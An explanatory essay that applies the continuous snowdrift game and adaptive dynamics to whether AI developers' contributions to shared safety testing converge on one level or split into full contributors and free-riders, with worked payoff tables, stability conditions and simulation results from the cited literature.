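# Will AI developers' contributions to shared safety work split into full contributors and free-riders, or settle at one moderate level?

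## What is being asked, and why treat shared safety work as a snowdrift game?

Shared safety work is safety testing, tools, standards or research that benefits several developers of artificial intelligence (AI), whoever contributed to it. It could include a common set of tests for whether a model helps people build weapons, the software that runs those tests, or an agreed format for reporting failures. Developers can contribute money, staff, computing power and access to their own models. Economists call the result a public good, which means everyone in a group can use it, including members who did nothing to produce it.

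Each developer chooses its contribution level, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the most it could put in), and each gains from the total. A developer that benefits while contributing nothing or almost nothing is a free-rider. Over time, as developers watch one another and adjust, their levels might settle at one moderate value, or they might split into full contributors and free-riders. *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors* (Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback, 2004) uses a model from evolutionary biology, the continuous snowdrift game, to explain how participants who start out identical can split into large and near-zero contributors. In this model, a split could arise without differences in wealth or conscience between firms. The continuous game grew out of a simpler one with only two choices.

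### The game with two choices

Two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift that blocks the road. Each can shovel or stay in the car. If both shovel, they share the work and both get home. If only one shovels, both still get home, but that driver does all the work. If neither shovels, neither gets home.

In the AI version of the game, two developers replace the drivers, and a set of safety tests that both need replaces the cleared road. The tests are worth b to each developer, and producing them costs c in total. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) gives the four possible payoffs in these terms. The last two columns show them for a benefit of 10 and two different costs.

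| What happens | Payoff to the developer | Cost 6 | Cost 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It free-rides and the other contributes | T = b | 10 | 10 |
| Both contribute | R = b − c/2 | 7 | 3 |
| It contributes and the other free-rides | S = b − c | 4 | −4 |
| Neither contributes | P = 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a cost of 6, the payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P, which defines the snowdrift game. Each developer's best choice is the opposite of the other's. It does better by free-riding when the other contributes, because T is larger than R, and by contributing when the other does not, because S is larger than P.

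If the cost is 14, the last two payoffs change places and the order becomes T > R > P > S. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model of failed cooperation. Each developer now does better by free-riding, whatever the other does, so both free-ride and get nothing, although each would have got 3 if both had contributed. The order changes when the whole job costs more than it is worth to one developer alone.

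The two games give different forecasts for a large population whose members meet in random pairs. Let n be the share of contributors. The average payoffs are then:

- for a contributor, n·R + (1 − n)·S
- for a free-rider, n·T + (1 − n)·P

Contributing pays better as long as (1 − n)(S − P) is larger than n(T − R). The first quantity is the gain from contributing when the partner free-rides, weighted by how often that happens. The second is the loss from contributing when the partner would have done the work anyway. The two balance at

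n = (S − P) / ((S − P) + (T − R)).

With a cost of 6 this gives 4/(4 + 3), or about 57 per cent contributors. Contributors earn more than free-riders when their share is below this level and less when it is above, and players copy whichever behaviour earns more, so the share returns to 57 per cent from either side. Lowering the cost to 2 raises the share to 89 per cent, and raising it to 9 lowers the share to 18 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma S − P is negative, so contributors earn less at every value of n and their share falls to zero.

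Some contribution thus survives in the snowdrift game without any contract, law or goodwill, but less than the group would want. When 57 per cent of players contribute, the average payoff is 5.7, compared with 7 if everyone contributed.

### Which game fits safety testing

If a developer would still do some testing when it was sure that no rival would do any, S is larger than P and the snowdrift game is a reasonable starting point. If it would do none, the prisoner's dilemma is the better model. *The origin of cooperators and defectors* (Hauert, 2004), a tutorial that accompanied the original paper, distinguishes the two games by who benefits. In the prisoner's dilemma the benefits of contributing go only to others, while in the snowdrift game the contributor also gets some. But the snowdrift game also requires that the contributor's own benefit cover its own cost even when nobody else helps.

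Much pre-release testing is plausibly worthwhile for a developer even if no one else tests. Finding a dangerous failure before release may spare it an accident, a lawsuit and the loss of customers. Its rivals benefit as well, since a published test lets them check their own models cheaply. Yeast cells are in a similar position. A yeast cell secretes an enzyme that breaks down sugar around it, and neighbouring cells can eat the resulting food without making any enzyme. But a cell whose neighbours make none is better off making the enzyme than starving.

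Other safety work returns much less to the developer that pays for it. Research on a risk that would fall mainly on the public, or many years from now, costs a developer money today and may bring it almost nothing. Doebeli and Hauert describe a standard experiment with this structure. Six players receive $10 each and may put any part of it into a common pool, which the experimenter triples and divides equally among all six. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with $30. But a player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar they contribute, so a player who cares only about money contributes nothing. The simple forecast is that contributions to this kind of safety work will disappear unless something outside the game, such as reputation or punishment, sustains them.

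The snowdrift game also requires that T be larger than R, so that a developer does better by not contributing when its partner already contributes fully. Diminishing returns make this likely for testing, since the first thorough set of tests for some failure will catch most cases and a second set will catch a few more. It may not hold for all safety work. *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* (Sasaki and Okada, 2015) lists two other games in which R is larger than T. In one, contributing is always the better choice, so everybody does it and there is no dilemma. In the other, the stag hunt, contributing is better only if the partner contributes too, and the population ends up with all contributors or none, depending on how many contribute at the start. A common reporting format may be a stag hunt, since it is of little use to a single adopter.

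Ito and Doebeli (2019), in *The joint evolution of cooperation and competition*, point out that individuals who cooperate often also compete for what they have jointly produced, and that earlier theory mostly dealt with either cooperation or competition. AI developers sell to many of the same customers, so a rival's gain from shared tests can be partly a contributor's loss. In the game with a cost of 6, if each developer counts every point a rival earns as half a point lost, contributing alone is worth 4 − 5 = −1. That is worse than the 0 from doing nothing, so the snowdrift game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. How strongly developers feel this rivalry matters as much as the technical value of the tests.

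Nobody can look up how the payoffs rank. On EvoLudo, a website of interactive tutorials on evolutionary games, Hauert notes that even in field and laboratory studies of animals and microbes, researchers often struggle to rank the four payoffs, let alone measure them. The case for the snowdrift game is strongest for testing that protects the tester's own products, and weak for long-range research whose benefits are widely spread.

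### When contributions can take any level

A developer rarely faces a choice between a full contribution and none. It can lend two engineers or twenty, and open its models to outside testers for a day or a month. The continuous snowdrift game allows for this. If one developer contributes x and its partner y, the first earns

B(x + y) − C(x).

The benefit curve B gives each participant's benefit from the total contributed, and the cost curve C gives a contributor's cost from its own contribution. Both start at zero. Restricting x and y to 0 and 1 brings back the two-choice game, with T = B(1), R = B(2) − C(1), S = B(1) − C(1) and P = 0. The snowdrift order then holds when B(2) is larger than B(1) and

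B(2) − B(1) < C(1) < B(1).

In words, a full contribution costs less than the first one is worth and more than the second one adds.

The prisoner's dilemma also has a continuous version, with payoff B(y) − C(x), where x is a developer's own contribution and y is the other developer's. A developer's own contribution only lowers its payoff, so it always gains by contributing less, and contributions fall to zero. In the snowdrift version, a developer may gain by contributing a little more when the others free-ride and a little less when they contribute fully, so one would expect everyone to end up somewhere in the middle.

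Sometimes they do. Doebeli and Hauert show simulations of 10,000 individuals under two slightly different pairs of curves. In both, the curves draw a uniform population towards the same level, 0.6 of the maximum. In one simulation the population stayed there. In the other it reached the middle and then divided, with one group moving up towards full contribution and the other down towards none. The outcome depends on how the benefit and cost curves bend. After a complete split, the two groups are playing the original two-choice game, so the full contributors and free-riders that the simple game takes for granted have appeared by themselves. (Other curves carry everyone to zero, or everyone to the maximum.)

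Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback named the split the "tragedy of the commune", after the "tragedy of the commons", the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 term for the ruin of a shared resource that nobody has reason to conserve. In the tragedy of the commune, the group still produces the common good, but some members do nearly all the work. In *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*, Hauert says such unequal contributions create a serious risk of escalating conflict among people because they violate accepted ideas of fairness.

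At the stable mix in the example above, contributors and free-riders earn the same on average, 5.7 each; if they did not, one type would still be spreading. Contributors earn 4 when they meet a free-rider but 7 when they meet another contributor, while free-riders sometimes meet each other and earn nothing. These payoffs average out because each party meets many partners at random. A few AI developers deal with one another year after year, so the split could be unfair to those that contribute. A contributor permanently paired with a free-rider would earn 4 each time while its partner earned 10, and might well stop contributing out of resentment, a motive the model leaves out.

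### How contribution levels change

The payoff formula gives what a developer earns at each contribution level, but predicting how contributions change requires a further rule. The usual rule comes from adaptive dynamics, a method that follows a trait as small variants arise and spread whenever they do better than the prevailing type.

The method starts with a population in which everyone contributes the same amount. A rare variant then appears that contributes slightly more or slightly less. Because it is rare, nearly all its partners belong to the prevailing type, so its success depends on how well it does against them. Its advantage over the prevailing type is its invasion fitness. If this is positive, the variant spreads, usually until it has replaced the old type, and the test repeats from the new level. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics* (Brännström, Johansson and Von Festenberg,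 2013) names two ideas that make the procedure workable: the population settles down before the next variant arrives, and a variant's growth while it is still rare is enough to predict its fate.

Each replacement changes the conditions for the next, because the value of contributing depends on what everyone else contributes. Even if each new type does better than the one it replaces, the population can reach a level of contribution where variants that contribute more and variants that contribute less both do better than the prevailing type, which is where a split starts.

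In the biological version, a single parent produces offspring identical to itself except for an occasional small mutation. *Adaptive Dynamics* (Metz, 2012) lists this asexual inheritance and rare, small mutations among the method's simplifying assumptions. Metz acknowledges that the approach sacrifices accuracy in the details to show the larger picture, but adds that its results often hold under looser conditions.

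The social version replaces birth with imitation. In Sasaki and Okada's simulations, the computer picks two individuals at random and compares their payoffs. If the first has earned less, it may copy the second's contribution level, and the larger the payoff gap, the more likely it is to do so. Occasionally the computer adds a small random change to the level. For AI developers, this would mean that a firm looks at a more successful rival and adopts roughly the same level of safety spending. Hauert, in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, treats reproduction and cultural imitation as alternative routes for the same process, and the mathematics is the same for both.

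Two assumptions in this account are especially open to doubt when the participants are companies. One is that the benefit and cost curves keep their shape while contributions drift, which may take a long time if the steps are small. New models can make old tests useless or new ones more expensive. Useful tests also outlast the year in which somebody paid for them, and durability changes the dynamics even in the two-choice game. In the model of *The Durability of Public Goods Changes the Dynamics*, the population still approaches the usual snowdrift mix, but if the good is durable enough, the population swings on the way between long periods when almost everyone contributes and long periods when almost everyone free-rides.

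The other assumption is one-parent transmission, meaning that each newcomer or imitator copies its contribution level from a single developer. Metz notes that only some of the theory carries over to inheritance from two parents. A company that surveys its competitors and aims for the industry average has, in effect, several parents. If it sees one rival contributing 0.9 and another contributing 0.1 and settles on 0.5, it adds a contributor to the middle range that a split would have emptied.

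## When does the model predict a split, and when one common level?

Consider a large population of developers that meet in random pairs, each pair sharing the results of one safety project. At the start all of them contribute the same amount, x. *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors* works out where this common level moves and whether it stays common. The answer depends on the shapes of the benefit and cost curves, and the simplest shapes that give varied results are quadratic:

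B(s) = b1·s + b2·s²

C(x) = c1·x + c2·x²

Here s is the two partners' total contribution, and x is one developer's own. The slopes of the benefit and cost curves at zero are b1 and c1, while b2 and c2 describe how the curves bend. A negative b2 means diminishing returns, so each further unit of testing adds less than the last. A negative c2 means decelerating costs, so each further unit costs less than the last, and a positive c2 means accelerating costs.

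Two sets of numbers will serve as examples. The splitting example has b1 = 6, b2 = −1.4, c1 = 4.8 and c2 = −1.6. The merging example has b1 = 7, b2 = −1.7, c1 = 4.6 and c2 = −1.

### Which way contributions move

When everyone contributes x, each pair's total is 2x and each developer earns B(2x) − C(x). Suppose that one developer now switches to a different level, y. Its partners still contribute x, so it earns B(x + y) − C(y), and its invasion fitness is

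f = B(x + y) − C(y) − [B(2x) − C(x)].

Write h for the size of the change, y − x. The change alters the developer's benefit by B′(2x)·h + b2·h² and its cost by C′(x)·h + c2·h². B′(2x) is the marginal benefit, meaning what a small extra unit adds when the pair's total is 2x, and C′(x) is the marginal cost of that unit. Subtracting the cost from the benefit gives

f = D(x)·h + (b2 − c2)·h², where D(x) = B′(2x) − C′(x).

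For a small change, h² is much smaller than h, so the sign of D(x) determines whether the common level rises or falls. It rises if D(x) is positive, because developers that contribute slightly more do better, and falls if D(x) is negative. Hauert notes that if a slightly different level can spread when rare, it also replaces the old one, so the population stays uniform as its level changes.

With the quadratic curves, the marginal benefit is b1 + 4·b2·x and the marginal cost is c1 + 2·c2·x. Therefore

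D(x) = (b1 − c1) − (2·c2 − 4·b2)·x.

In the splitting example, D is 1.2 − 2.4x, where x is the level everyone contributes. If everyone contributes 0.2, D is 0.72 and each developer earns 1.280. A developer that raises its contribution to 0.3 earns 1.354 and one that cuts it to 0.1 earns 1.210, so contributions rise. If everyone contributes 0.8, D is −0.72 and a developer earns more by cutting its contribution. Contributions therefore fall toward 0.5, even though every developer earns more when all contribute 0.8 than when all contribute 0.5.

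The movement stops where D is zero, at the singular level

x* = (b1 − c1) / (2·c2 − 4·b2).

This is 1.2/2.4 = 0.5 in the splitting example and 2.4/4.8 = 0.5 in the merging example, so a uniform population moves toward the same contribution level in both.

The model can predict a split or a moderate common level only if at least one of the curves bends. If both were straight lines, D would equal b1 − c1 at every level, and contributions would rise to the maximum or fall to zero. *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (2025) reports the same result for straight-line benefits in populations with a fixed network of contacts, where contributions rise to the maximum if the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds a threshold and otherwise disappear.

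### Why there are two stability tests

A population that arrives at the singular level may stay there or come apart. Since D is zero at that level, the formula for invasion fitness shrinks to

f = (b2 − c2)·h².

The square is positive whether the developer contributes more or less than the others, so variants above and below the common level either both gain or both lose. They lose if b2 is smaller than c2, which makes the level evolutionarily stable, and gain if b2 is larger.

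A separate test determines whether the population reaches the singular level at all. Contributions must rise when they are below the level and fall when they are above it, so D must decrease as x increases. This happens when 2·b2 is smaller than c2, and the level is then convergence stable. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) applies the same two tests to another problem, using convergence stability to determine whether a population that starts nearby can reach the level and evolutionary stability to determine whether the level is an endpoint.

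Both tests come from the same invasion fitness, but *Continuously stable strategies as evolutionary branching points* (2010) points out that they generally set different conditions. In the snowdrift game, the conditions differ by a factor of two because the benefit depends on the combined contributions of two partners. If every developer raises its contribution by 0.1, each pair's total rises by 0.2, but if only one developer does so, its pair's total rises by 0.1. Diminishing returns therefore lower the marginal benefit twice as much when all developers raise their contributions as when only one does, while the marginal cost changes by the same amount in both cases.

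In the splitting example, the last column shows the direction in which a small further change would raise a developer's own payoff in each situation.

| Situation | Marginal benefit | Marginal cost | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 0.5 | 3.20 | 3.20 | neither |
| Everyone at 0.6 | 2.64 | 2.88 | less |
| Everyone at 0.4 | 3.76 | 3.52 | more |
| One developer at 0.6, the rest at 0.5 | 2.92 | 2.88 | more |
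| One developer at 0.4, the rest at 0.5 | 3.48 | 3.52 | less |

If all developers have moved away from a contribution of 0.5, each gains by moving back towards it, but if only one has moved away, that developer gains by moving further.

Branching requires both of these conditions together:

2·b2 < c2 < b2 < 0.

For branching to occur, the marginal cost must fall faster than the marginal benefit as contributions grow, but less than twice as fast. In the splitting example, c2 is −1.6, which lies between −2.8 and −1.4. In the merging example, c2 is −1, which is above b2 = −1.7, so the population stays together. Accelerating costs make c2 positive, which rules out branching, as Sasaki and Okada note.

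Suppose the early part of a safety testing programme is expensive, because a developer has to hire a team and build the software, and later tests cost much less. A developer with a half-sized programme has paid for the expensive part but made little use of the cheap part. If the shared benefit of each additional test falls slowly enough, the developer does better by either expanding the programme or shrinking it and relying on others.

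If the two bends match exactly (b2 = c2), every variant does as well as the prevailing type at the singular level, and only chance can split the population. According to Sasaki and Okada, the same thing happens when a contribution "level" is really a frequency. For example, a developer might join half of all joint projects and contribute fully to each. Its average contribution is 0.5, but its expected benefit and cost change in strict proportion to how often it joins. The method cannot predict whether such a population stays uniform.

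The EvoLudo tutorial misprints one of these conditions. Its paragraph on the "attractor", a level that is both convergence stable and evolutionarily stable, gives 2·b2 < c2 < b2 < 0, which is the condition for branching. When returns diminish, the correct condition for an attractor is that c2 is larger than b2. The box "Adaptive dynamics in a nutshell" on the same page gives the correct conditions. A later wiki version, Hauert's *Origin of Cooperators and Defectors*, contains the same misprint and the same correct box.

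### The five outcomes

Branching and a stable common level are two of five possible outcomes. The values of D at the two ends of the scale, D(0) and D(1), narrow down which outcome occurs. D(0) is the net gain per unit from starting to contribute when nobody else does. D(1) is the net gain per unit from the last bit of a full contribution when everyone else also contributes fully. Doebeli and Hauert illustrate each outcome with a simulation, and the table gives their numbers and the resulting values of D.

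| Outcome | b1, b2, c1, c2 | D(0) | D(1) | Singular level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contribute fully | 7, −1.5, 2, −1 | 5 | 1 | none in range |
| None contribute | 7, −1.5, 8, −1 | −1 | −5 | none in range |
| Tipping point | 3.4, −0.5, 4, −1.5 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Stable moderate level | 7, −1.5, 4.6, −1 | 2.4 | −1.6 | 0.6 |
| Branching | 6, −1.4, 4.56, −1.6 | 1.44 | −0.96 | 0.6 |

All developers contribute fully when doing more work brings each of them a net benefit at every level of contribution, whatever the others do. This might be true of basic reliability tests that each developer needs to sell its product. Every developer would run them at full scale for its own sake, and its rivals would benefit as a side effect. Biologists call this by-product mutualism.

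In the example with no contributions, the first work a developer does costs it 8 per unit and returns only 7. Each developer gains by doing slightly less than the rest, and the others follow until no one contributes. They would all prefer to keep the work going, since each would earn 1.8 if everyone contributed 0.6. A joint research programme on a distant risk could end this way if each member trimmed its budget a little every year, even if no member ever decided to close it.

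These two examples and the stable moderate one differ only in c1, the cost per unit at the start. With the other three numbers fixed, the singular level is (7 − c1)/4. It rises as c1 falls, and contributions reach the maximum once c1 is 3 or less. A subsidy that takes a fixed amount off each unit of testing would lower c1 and so raise the common level. It would not affect whether developers split, because b2 and c2 stay the same. A percentage discount on all costs shrinks c2 as well as c1, so it can also prevent a split. In the splitting example, a 20 per cent discount changes c2 from −1.6 to −1.28, which is above b2 = −1.4, so the population would settle at a common level of about 0.71.

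When there is a tipping point, the outcome depends on the starting level. In the table's example, a population that starts at 0.7 rises to full contribution, while one that starts at 0.5 falls to none. Here marginal cost falls faster than marginal benefit even when all developers increase their contributions together. Two groups of developers with identical technology and incentives could end up at opposite extremes because one began with larger safety teams.

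But the two extremes in this example are stable only against small changes. When everyone contributes fully, each developer earns 2.3. A developer that cuts its contribution to 0.9 earns 2.27, so it has reason to return to full contribution, but one that stops contributing earns 2.9. When nobody contributes, a developer that jumps to full contribution earns 0.4 instead of nothing. Such jumps do not occur in the biological model, because mutations are small. But a company can close a department in a week, so a tipping point is a less reliable forecast for developers than for microbes.

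The stable moderate level does not have this weakness. With quadratic curves, f is (b2 − c2)·h² for changes of any size, so a developer loses by leaving the common level, however far it moves. Developers would therefore run safety programmes of similar size. If one hired more testers, the extra results would not be worth their salaries, and if it dismissed its testers, it would lose more in protection than it saved.

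Branching at first looks the same as settling at one common level. Developers with large programmes cut them, developers with small ones expand them, and their contributions approach a common level. Under branching, some developers then begin to do more and others less. If AI developers' spending on shared safety work were converging today, that would be evidence against a tipping point, but a split could still follow.

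### How the split unfolds

The table shows what a single developer earns in the splitting example when all its partners contribute 0.5.

| Own contribution | Benefit | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.266 | 1.664 | 2.602 |
| 0.5 | 4.600 | 2.000 | 2.600 |
| 0.6 | 4.906 | 2.304 | 2.602 |

A developer that cuts its contribution to 0.4 lowers its costs by 0.336 and its benefits by 0.334. One that increases its contribution to 0.6 raises its costs by 0.304 and its benefits by 0.306. Either change increases the developer's payoff by 0.002, which matches the formula (b2 − c2)·h² = 0.2 × 0.01. In the merging example, either change reduces the payoff by 0.007, from 3.250 to 3.243.

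The advantage of a small move away from 0.5 is less than 0.1% of the payoff. A developer that moved from 0.2 to 0.3 while everyone else was at 0.2 gained 0.074, or 37 times as much. The incentive to approach the middle is therefore much stronger than the initial incentive to leave it, which ordinary fluctuations in a company's results could hide. But the gain from leaving grows with the square of the distance, and a developer that went straight from 0.5 to 0 or 1 would gain 0.05.

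The more successful level took over at every earlier step, but neither of the two new levels can, because each does well when it is rare. If everyone else contributed 0.6, a developer at 0.4 would earn 0.056 more than they do, and a developer at 0.6 would have the same advantage if everyone else contributed 0.4. Sasaki and Okada show that under branching, for every pair of levels on opposite sides of the singular level, each level has an advantage when it is rare. The two groups therefore coexist, and their shares adjust until both earn the same, which for 0.4 and 0.6 happens when the groups are equal in size.

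Once the population consists of these two groups, a developer's payoff depends on its own contribution as follows.

| Own contribution | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 2.594 | 2.588 | 2.586 | 2.588 | 2.594 |

Plotted against contribution, the payoff is a U-shaped curve because b2 − c2 is positive. Its lowest point is exactly halfway between the two groups because both earn the same. A high contributor therefore gains by contributing more, and a low contributor gains by contributing less. When the groups have moved to 0.7 and 0.3, the lowest point is again halfway between them, so both still gain by moving further apart.

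The slope of the valley at each group's position is (b2 − c2) times the distance between the groups. With b2 − c2 = 0.2, the slope is 0.04 when the groups are at 0.4 and 0.6, and nearly 0.2 when they are almost at 0 and 1. The incentive to diverge therefore grows as the groups separate, and with quadratic curves they keep moving apart until they reach the ends of the scale.

Once the two groups reach full contribution and no contribution, they play the two-choice snowdrift game with payoffs T = 4.6, R = 3.2, S = 1.4 and P = 0. The stable share of contributors is 1.4/(1.4 + 1.4), or one half. Full contributors and free-riders then both earn 2.30 on average, less than the 2.60 that everyone earned before the split. A developer that kept contributing 0.5 would earn 2.25. Small steps towards 0.5 raised a developer's payoff while the population was still approaching that level, but after the split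 it is the worst level a developer can choose.

In the model, small random differences in contribution determine which group a developer joins. Real developers differ in size and wealth, so chance would probably matter less for them.

### Simulations and other curves

The derivation assumes an infinitely large population and infinitely small changes. Doebeli and Hauert simulated a finite population in which about one copy in a hundred differed from its original, typically by 0.005. All five outcomes appeared as predicted, in runs of 15,000 to 40,000 generations. A variant 0.005 away from the branching point gains only 0.000005 by the formula above, yet the simulated population split.

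The simulations are good evidence that the mathematics is right, but not a basis for estimating how many years a split among companies would take. AI developers will not go through tens of thousands of rounds of copying. They can also change a budget by much more than half a per cent of the maximum at a time, and larger departures from the middle bring disproportionately larger gains.

The result is more sensitive to the assumption that developers always work in pairs. Brännström, Gross and colleagues (2010), in *Consequences of fluctuating group size for the evolution of cooperation*, repeated the branching simulation with the original numbers and obtained the same split. They then gave each project either one participant or three, with equal probability. The average was still two, but the population stayed at one moderate level instead of splitting.

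A calculation with the splitting example suggests why. If the benefit depends on the average contribution in a group, a developer working alone changes that average twice as much as one in a pair, and a developer in a group of three changes it two-thirds as much. Diminishing returns on a developer's own work scale with the square of these ratios, so they are 4 times as strong for the lone developer and 4/9 as strong in the group of three. A quarter of the developers are alone and three-quarters are in threes, so the average strength is 1/4 × 4 + 3/4 × 4/9 = 4/3 of the strength in pairs. Multiplying b2 = −1.4 by 4/3 gives −1.87, which is below c2 = −1.6, so variants around 0.5 now lose.

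Brännström and colleagues prove that sufficiently large fluctuations in group size always prevent branching when costs are subtracted from benefits, as they are here. Developers that run some tests alone and others in a consortium may therefore be less likely to split than those that always work with one partner.

Real benefit and cost curves are unlikely to be exactly quadratic. The same two tests apply to other smooth curves, with b2 and c2 replaced by half the curvature of B and C at the singular level. But the curvature can vary along these curves, so there can be several singular levels, and the groups need not end up at the extremes. The EvoLudo tutorial includes simulations of two such cases, with contribution levels that range well beyond 1. Both use a logarithmic cost, ln(c·x + 1), which rises more slowly as x increases.

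In one of the two cases, the benefit grows with the square root of the total contribution, and the model has a tipping point near 4 and a branching point below it. A uniform population that starts above the tipping point rises to the maximum. One that starts below it falls to the branching point and splits. The upper group then climbs past 4 to the maximum, because the tipping point applies only to a uniform population. After the split, many of a high contributor's partners give very little, so its extra work adds more benefit than it would among other high contributors.

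In the other case the benefit is b(1 − e^(−s)), which approaches a ceiling. The population splits here too, but the upper group stops at about 2.1, short of the maximum. Near the ceiling, the marginal benefit falls towards zero faster than the marginal cost does, so beyond some point the cost of further work exceeds its benefit even for a developer whose partners do nothing. In the square-root case the marginal cost shrinks faster, so the upper group has no reason to stop.

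Safety tests for a well-defined hazard probably resemble the case with a ceiling, because the number of failures to find is finite. A split would then leave some developers with substantial but limited programmes and others with very small ones. This case also has a tipping point close to zero, so contributions that start very small fall to zero and never reach the level at which the population could split.

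Even with quadratic curves, the lower group can settle above zero if developers have another way to influence one another. *Evolution of cooperation and costly incentives in the continuous snowdrift game* (2016) uses the same numbers as the splitting example and adds a second trait, a voluntary reward that one player can give another. The population begins with full contributions and full rewards. Rewards disappear, contributions fall to 0.5, and the population splits there. After the upper group reaches full contribution, its members begin to give rewards again. The lower group, which had been moving towards zero, then reverses and settles at 0.29.

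## Can developers who are already divided come back to one level?

Some AI developers may already do most of the shared safety work while others do almost none, because of their history or wealth. Sasaki and Okada therefore start with the stable mix of full contributors and free-riders that the two-choice game produces, then let contribution levels change in small steps. Depending on the cost and benefit curves, the two groups either stay apart or merge. In merging, which is the reverse of branching, the full contributors gradually do less and the free-riders gradually do more until all contribute the same moderate amount.

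### How the two groups move

Suppose that a share n of developers contributes x1 and the rest contribute a smaller amount, x2. A developer that contributes y then earns, on average,

n·B(x1 + y) + (1 − n)·B(x2 + y) − C(y).

With quadratic curves, the only term containing y² is (b2 − c2)·y², whatever the sizes of the groups. If b2 is larger than c2, the graph of payoff against contribution is the valley that drives two groups apart after a split. If b2 is smaller than c2, the graph is a hill. Copying adjusts the shares until both groups earn the same, so the top of the hill lies halfway between them and each group gains by moving towards the other. Sasaki and Okada write the movement as

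rate of change of x1 = m1·(b2 − c2)·(x1 − x2)

rate of change of x2 = −m2·(b2 − c2)·(x1 − x2)

The positive numbers m1 and m2 are the rates at which new variants arise in the two groups. Each rate is proportional to its group's share, because a larger group produces more variants.

The table shows what a developer earns in each example when half of its potential partners contribute 1 and the other half contribute 0.

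| Own contribution | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging example | 2.650 | 2.713 | 2.825 | 2.713 | 2.650 |
| Splitting example | 2.300 | 2.282 | 2.250 | 2.282 | 2.300 |

In the merging example, a full contributor that cuts its contribution to 0.9 saves 0.270 in costs and loses 0.207 in benefits. A free-rider that starts to contribute 0.1 adds 0.450 in costs and gains 0.513 in benefits. Each is better off by 0.063. The two groups are equally large, so their contributions change at the same speed and meet at 0.5. In the splitting example, either change leaves the developer that makes it worse off by 0.018, so the division lasts.

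The pull towards the middle weakens as the groups approach each other. At 0.75 and 0.25, the pull is half as strong as at the start, so the gap takes as long to shrink from 0.5 to 0.25 as it took to shrink from 1 to 0.5. Given the same supply of variants and the same response to payoff differences, the gap in the merging example closes 3.5 times as fast as the gap in the splitting example opens, because b2 − c2 is −0.7 in the merging example and 0.2 in the splitting example.

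These equations assume that copying keeps the two groups' payoffs equal while their levels change. Companies may not switch between free-riding and full contribution readily enough for that, but the result does not depend heavily on this assumption. If there are too many free-riders, for example, both groups have an additional incentive to contribute more, and both may raise their contributions for a while. This additional incentive is the same for both, so the difference between their incentives is still 2·(b2 − c2)·(x1 − x2). As long as the groups respond equally fast, the gap between their levels closes when b2 is smaller than c2.

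### When one group disappears

Groups of unequal size can come together in another way. With b1 = 8.7, b2 = −1.1, c1 = 4.6 and c2 = 1, costs accelerate and the two-choice payoffs are T = 7.6, R = 7.4, S = 2 and P = 0. The stable mix has 91 per cent contributors, ten times as many as free-riders, so the contributors' level changes ten times as fast.

Once the contributors have cut their level from 1 to about 0.95, free-riding is no longer an advantage. A lone free-rider among developers that all contribute 0.95 earns 7.27, while the others earn 7.29. The remaining free-riders therefore switch to the contributors' level. Everyone then keeps cutting until they reach the singular level, 0.64. This last fall, of about a third in everyone's contribution, would not show up in a count of free-riders.

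Sasaki and Okada show that losing one group does not change the end point, because the surviving group is uniform and moves to the convergence stable singular level. Neither of the two equal groups in the merging example has to disappear, because each keeps an advantage when rare as they approach 0.5 from opposite sides.

### What the simulations add

Sasaki and Okada also simulated the merging example with 10,000 individuals, half contributing 1 and half contributing 0. The two groups moved together and formed a single cluster. Random changes in level occurred with probability 0.01 and had a standard deviation of 0.005. The figure caption gives 0.005 as the variance, which would make a typical change about 0.07, but the method description defines it as the standard deviation.

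Each individual's payoff came from a single encounter, so luck with partners often decided who copied whom. The groups still merged, which is some evidence that the result holds when payoff comparisons are noisy. The evidence is weaker for AI developers, because there are far fewer than 10,000 of them and luck is less likely to average out.

The simulation of the splitting example began with nobody contributing. The population rose to a middle level of contribution and then divided. This run tested only whether a split forms. The evidence on whether an existing split will last comes from the equations.

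### Does merging leave developers better off?

In both examples, developers earn more on average when they all contribute 0.5 than when half contribute fully and half free-ride, although the average contribution is the same.

| | Merging example | Splitting example |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff when fully divided | 2.65 | 2.30 |
| Average payoff when all contribute 0.5 | 3.25 | 2.60 |
| Best common level | 0.81 | 0.90 |
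| Average payoff at the best common level | 3.81 | 3.24 |

The difference comes from how the work is spread over projects. If everyone contributes 0.5, each pair contributes 1. In the divided population, a quarter of the pairs contribute 2, half contribute 1, and a quarter contribute nothing. Because of diminishing returns, the pairs with double effort gain less than the pairs with no effort lose. In the merging example, this uneven spread lowers the average benefit by 0.85. It also saves 0.25 in costs, because one full programme costs less than two half-sized ones, so the net loss is 0.60. In the splitting example, the average benefit falls by 0.70 and costs fall by 0.40.

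For a given average contribution, unequal levels lower the average payoff by (c2 − 2·b2) times the variance of the contributions. That coefficient is positive whenever the singular level is convergence stable. So whenever a uniform population can split, splitting makes the distribution of work less efficient, even though each step away from the middle raises the payoff of the developer that takes it. As Hauert notes, selection favours individuals that do better than others, and the average payoff can fall as a result.

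Neither merging nor dividing gives developers the best average payoff. At 0.5 in the merging example, a developer that contributes slightly more loses and gains the same amount, 3.6 per unit, so it has no reason to do more, even though its partner would also gain 3.6 per unit. Developers that took their partners' gains into account would all contribute 0.81. Merging gives them 85 per cent of the best average payoff, compared with 71 per cent for the full division in the splitting example. The parameters of the branching simulation on EvoLudo give a similar gap, between a singular level of 0.6 and a best common level of 0.93.

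Sasaki and Okada find that merging can also lower the average contribution, the average payoff or both, depending on the parameters. Their formula for the change in the average contribution implies that the common level will lie between the old average and one half. It will therefore be lower than the old average if more than half of the developers were full contributors before merging, and higher if fewer than half were.

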